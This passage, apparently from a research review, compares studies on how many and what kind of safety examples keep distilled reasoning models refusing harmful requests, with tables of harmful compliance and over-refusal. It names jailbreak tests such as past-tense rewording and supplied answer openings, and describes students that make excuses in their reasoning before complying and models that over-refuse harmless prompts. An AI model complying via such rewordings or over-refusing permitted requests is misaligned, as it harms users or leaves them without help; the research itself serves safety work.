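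Fifty safety examples, the smallest number tested, were enough to keep refusal in place. With them, the student answered 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, about the same as its starting checkpoint, compared with 80.2% without them. Its scores on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and on GPQA did not fall. Fifty examples also worked on a Llama model. The table gives harmful compliance rates in percent.

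| Requests | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama student | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| StrongREJECT, reworded in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| StrongREJECT, with the start of an answer supplied | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The safety examples contain only plain requests, which means much of the protection carried over to attacks the student had not seen in training. More examples of the same kind added little. A Llama model trained on all of STAR-1 still answered 7.8% of the StrongREJECT requests and 21.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Fifty examples was the smallest number tested, so fewer might have worked.

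Fifty examples also have more influence than their number suggests. The s1 recipe passes over the data five times in batches of about 16, so slightly more than half of the weight updates would include at least one safety example. An example also changes the weights more when the student gives its tokens less probability, so the safety examples pull the student back more strongly as the maths solutions move it further from safe responses.

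The added examples did not stop the student from making excuses. GPT-5 found at least one excuse in the reasoning traces for about 37% of the student's safe outputs. Some of these excuses may be mild. For example, when asked how to write a boot sector virus, the student considered discussing such viruses in a historical context, then refused. Yong and Bach also found that the student was less inclined to comply before it started to reason, which may be why the excuses no longer led to harmful answers.

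### Number or share

The number of safety examples may matter less than their share of the training data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed measurements of how harmful compliance changes with the number of safety examples, though for ordinary instructions instead of reasoning traces. They trained a Llama 2 model with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, then measured its compliance with the jailbreak prompts in SALAD-Bench. They chose the safety examples either at random or by taking refusals evenly from every category of harm.

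| Safety examples | Share of training data | Chosen at random | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Fifty safety examples did little to preserve refusal in this study, although 50 were enough for s1.1-7B. But those 50 made up 4.8% of the s1.1 mixture, the same share as 1,000 examples in this table. At that share, harmful compliance was in single digits in both studies. The share of safety examples may therefore matter more than their number, but the studies differ in models, requests and training data. The shares would also change if they were measured in tokens. If a maths solution averaged 5,000 tokens and a safety example 300, the 50 examples would supply only 0.3%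 of the tokens in the s1.1 mixture.

The starting checkpoint also differs. Pham and colleagues appear to have started from the pretrained Llama 2, so the safety examples would have had to teach refusal instead of preserving it. They also compared four other models on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4. With 100 random safety examples, the pretrained Llama 3 scored 1.80 and its chat version scored 0.83. Earlier safety training may make a small number of safety examples more effective. But without a score for each model trained without safety examples, it's also possible that the chat model lost less refusal to begin with.

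Commercial developers can train on far more examples. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) documents the fine-tuning data for a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. The main stage includes 79,247 safety examples, or 0.88% of the 9.05 million examples in the mixture. About 34,000 have a reasoning trace and 45,000 do not, because users can turn the model's thinking off. SK Telecom also filtered out examples of excessive refusal.

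This share is less than a fifth of that in Yong and Bach's smallest mixture, but it amounts to about 1,600 times as many examples. SK Telecom's choice of 0.88% doesn't show that this share is enough. The company trained the model from scratch, so the examples were not meant to protect an earlier chat model's refusals, and later reinforcement learning also targeted safety.

### Training on safety examples after distillation

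Many developers add safety examples only after distillation, to restore the student's refusal. This differs from adding them during distillation, because the student is not training at the same time on maths solutions that weaken refusal. Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples to restore refusal in models that had lost it after brief training on Alpaca.

*SAFEPATH*, which trains a model only to begin its reasoning trace with a safety-minded opening, found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B needed similarly few safety examples. The study varied the ratio of harmful requests to maths problems in the training data. Eight harmful requests, 10% of the full safety set, produced most of the safety gain on BeaverTails, a set of questions about harmful topics, and larger shares changed little.

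Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) needed many more safety examples in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples, and 1,000 lowered harmful compliance far more than 100 did. Their tests were harder, since two of the three applied jailbreak methods to the requests. They also trained the student on whole responses instead of one fixed phrase.

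The effect of safety examples also depends on the learning rate. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that, with 1,000 examples, harmful compliance was substantially higher at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ than at 5 × 10⁻⁶, because the student learned less from each example at the lower rate. Rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ also made the student less safe and damaged its reasoning.

### What the safety traces contain

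A thousand examples can also fail if they are the wrong kind. Zhang, Loye and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 respond to harmful requests in jailbreak templates and used a safety classifier to keep only the safe responses. They compared these examples with several other kinds, each time using 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in percent. "All tests" is the average over plain requests and two jailbreak methods, and over-refusal is the share of 150 harmless but alarming prompts that the student refused.

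| Safety examples | Harmful compliance, plain requests | Harmful compliance, all tests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 63.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces | 20.0 | 38.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces, told to refuse at once | 4.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Short traces by GPT-4o | 4.0 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Checklist of harm categories | 12.0 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Refusals with an empty thinking block | 62.0 | 63.3 | 10.0 |

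There were only 50 plain requests, so each answer shifts that column by two points, but the large differences are still clear. The student trained on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces answered more than a third of the harmful requests, even though a classifier had judged every training response safe. Short traces worked about as well as long ones, so the student didn't need to learn elaborate reasoning about safety.

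To find out what was wrong with the ordinary traces, Zhang, Loye and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model check them for five risky patterns. Some traces never identified the request as harmful. Others wavered over the request itself, added dangerous details while explaining why to refuse it, or reached one conclusion and acted on another. The fifth pattern was weak vacillation, in which the trace rejected the harmful request but hesitated over the harmless parts of the prompt, such as an instruction to play a character.

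The safety classifier removed most of the other patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. Zhang, Loye and colleagues then trained on sets of 250 examples. Removing the other four patterns did not change harmful compliance, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%. The hesitation is harmless in itself, but a student model that imitates it may go along with part of a jailbreak prompt and then with the rest. Only 6.6% of the traces had none of the patterns, so filtering would discard most of the data. The researchers changed the instructions to DeepSeek-R1 instead.

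### Safety data that weakens refusal

Some safety datasets make a model worse at refusing harmful requests. *DataRx* tested this by training three chat models with LoRA on each of seven tasks, including maths, code, medical questions and translation. Each training set had one safety example per 100 task examples, taken from BeaverTails or Aegis, another public dataset. The table shows harmful compliance in percent, averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

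| Added safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

A random 1% from Aegis cut Llama's harmful compliance by almost two-thirds, while a random 1% from BeaverTails nearly tripled it. A likely reason is that many BeaverTails responses aren't refusals. Pham and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses to about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails questions as refusals. At every amount they tried, the rewritten examples protected a model better than the original responses labelled safe. In a separate test with 50 examples at a time, refusals of harmful requests also worked better than careful answers to them.

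The selected examples in the table are those that most differ from what the model would do anyway. For each harmful request $x$, the researchers compared the safe response in the dataset with the model's own:

$$\text{gap}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{model}})$$

Here $R$ measures how much closer the activations at the end of a response are to those of known refusals than to those of harmful answers. A request that the model already refuses has a small gap, and the model has little left to learn from it. This agrees with a simpler test that used the same one-sentence refusal in every safety example. In that test, examples built on requests the model had answered lowered harmful compliance more than those built on requests it had refused.

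Even good safety data worked better for some tasks than for others. Random Aegis examples reduced Llama's harmful compliance from 31.0% to 5.4% when the task was GSM8K maths problems, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% when it was code. Mistral showed the same contrast, but Qwen did not. Many distillation datasets mix maths and code, so a number of safety examples that is enough for one may be too small for the other.

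More safety data sometimes made the models less safe, as when the researchers raised the share of BeaverTails examples in GSM8K training. With Aegis, a small share gave most of the benefit, and in some cases a larger share increased harmful compliance again. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the few kinds of harm in the selected examples. If so, a distiller can't assume that doubling an effective amount of safety data won't weaken refusal.

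The largest set of safety examples in these studies produced one of the worst results. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini to three chat models. They fine-tuned the models on o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages, without maths or other general data. They then tested them on 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The table gives the results as percentages.

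| Student | Harmful compliance before | After all responses | After simple refusals only | GSM8K accuracy, before → after all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 → 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 → 87.5 |

Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose by 16.6 percentage points. It averaged 19.7% across repeated runs, so the rise was not due to chance. Qwen's rise was statistically significant, but Llama's was small and could be due to chance.

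Many of the responses were not refusals, which seems to be the main problem. A judge model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully or work through an unsafe role-play without giving dangerous details. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. The boundary responses may have taught the students to engage with sensitive prompts but not where to stop.

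This explanation fits Gemma less well, because its harmful compliance more than doubled even when it trained only on simple refusals. All three models still did worse on the GSM8K maths benchmark after the boundary responses were removed, which suggests that the training itself damaged them. Using fewer safety examples and mixing them with general data might have avoided this, but the study didn't test it.

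### Over-refusal and lost reasoning

A student that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero. Yong and Bach report no test of over-refusal for their 50 examples, so their result shows that the student refuses harmful requests again, but not whether it can still tell them from harmless ones. Pham and colleagues found that as the number of safety examples grew, over-refusal rose and the gains in safety became smaller. In *DataRx*, too, lower harmful compliance generally came with more over-refusal.

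Adding harmless requests with helpful answers reduces over-refusal, but it also raises harmful compliance. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues left out their 100 harmless examples, harmful compliance was between 1.3% and 2.0%, depending on the kind of trace, but over-refusal reached 54.7%. With the harmless examples, harmful compliance was 4.0–7.3% and over-refusal was no more than 12%. The harmless prompts were different from the test prompts but came from the same benchmark, so these figures may overstate how well the method works.

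How much safety examples harm reasoning depends mostly on their form. Examples with a reasoning trace usually did little damage, but refusals with an empty thinking block could do a lot. After training on 1,000 such refusals, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, and Qwen3-14B's on a coding benchmark fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. The models may have learned to skip their reasoning on other problems too.

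A short opening phrase can have a similar effect. *SAFEPATH* trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B to open with "Let's think about safety first", which lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.4% to 84.0%, although its GPQA score rose. Training it to open with "I think it's a harmful request" instead lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 47.6%. Both versions of the model sometimes used their phrase on ordinary maths problems. The model could still solve the problem after the neutral phrase, but it tended to stop after calling the request harmful.

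### Can the dose identify the cause?

Fifty safety examples preserved refusal in s1.1-7B. We would expect this if refusal weakened because the training data lacked refusals, but the other explanations predict the same result, so it doesn't show that the lack of refusals was the cause.

A simple model shows why the curve can't settle the question. Let $a$ be the log-odds of refusal in the starting checkpoint, $d$ the loss from distillation and $b$ the gain from each of $n$ safety examples:

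$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(a - d + bn)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose that the starting checkpoint refuses 98% of harmful requests ($a = 3.9$), distillation takes away 5 and each safety example restores 0.1. The student refuses 25% of requests with no safety examples, 80% with 25 and 98% with 50. The curve is the same whether the loss of 5 came from missing refusals, a changed opening or excuses in the trace. In reality each additional example would probably help less than the one before, but that would not reveal the source of the loss either.

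The small number of examples needed does suggest that the student had not lost everything it needed to refuse. Learning to recognise every kind of harmful request from 50 examples would be hard, but if the student still recognises harm, as the probe studies indicate, it only has to connect that recognition to refusal again. *SAFEPATH* showed that some students need no safety examples. Inserting the opening phrase into the trace, without any training, reduced harmful compliance on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 9.8% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 14.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Neither student started from a chat model, so this doesn't show that earlier safety training survived distillation.

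The kind of example that works is more informative about why refusal weakens than the number of examples. A thousand refusals with an empty thinking block left R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's compliance on plain requests at about 60%, while 1,000 short traces cut it to 4%. This suggests that missing refusals aren't the whole problem, because both sets contain plenty. In the *SafeChain* experiment, this student already gave safe responses to nearly every request when its thinking block was empty, so it needed to learn how to reach a refusal from within a trace. This favours the explanations that involve reasoning. The result is less clear for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose compliance on plain requests fell from 46% to 32% after training on the empty-block refusals.

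More than a third of the safe outputs from Yong and Bach's repaired student still contained excuses, so an excuse alone isn't enough to make a student comply. The safety examples may have reduced the student's underlying inclination to comply, or taught it to consult a policy after making an excuse. Each STAR-1 example contains a harmful request, a trace that talks about the user, a policy check and a refusal, so the experiment can't show which of these restored refusal.

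Separating these explanations would take a few more runs of the same size. One student could train on the s1 data plus 50 harmful requests with plain refusals, and another on the s1 data plus 50 harmless requests whose traces check a policy and then answer. A third could train on the s1 data with 50 of the maths traces reworded to begin with "the user is asking", and no safety examples. The second and third students would have no refusals in their training data, so if either kept refusing harmful requests, the lack of refusals could not be the whole cause.
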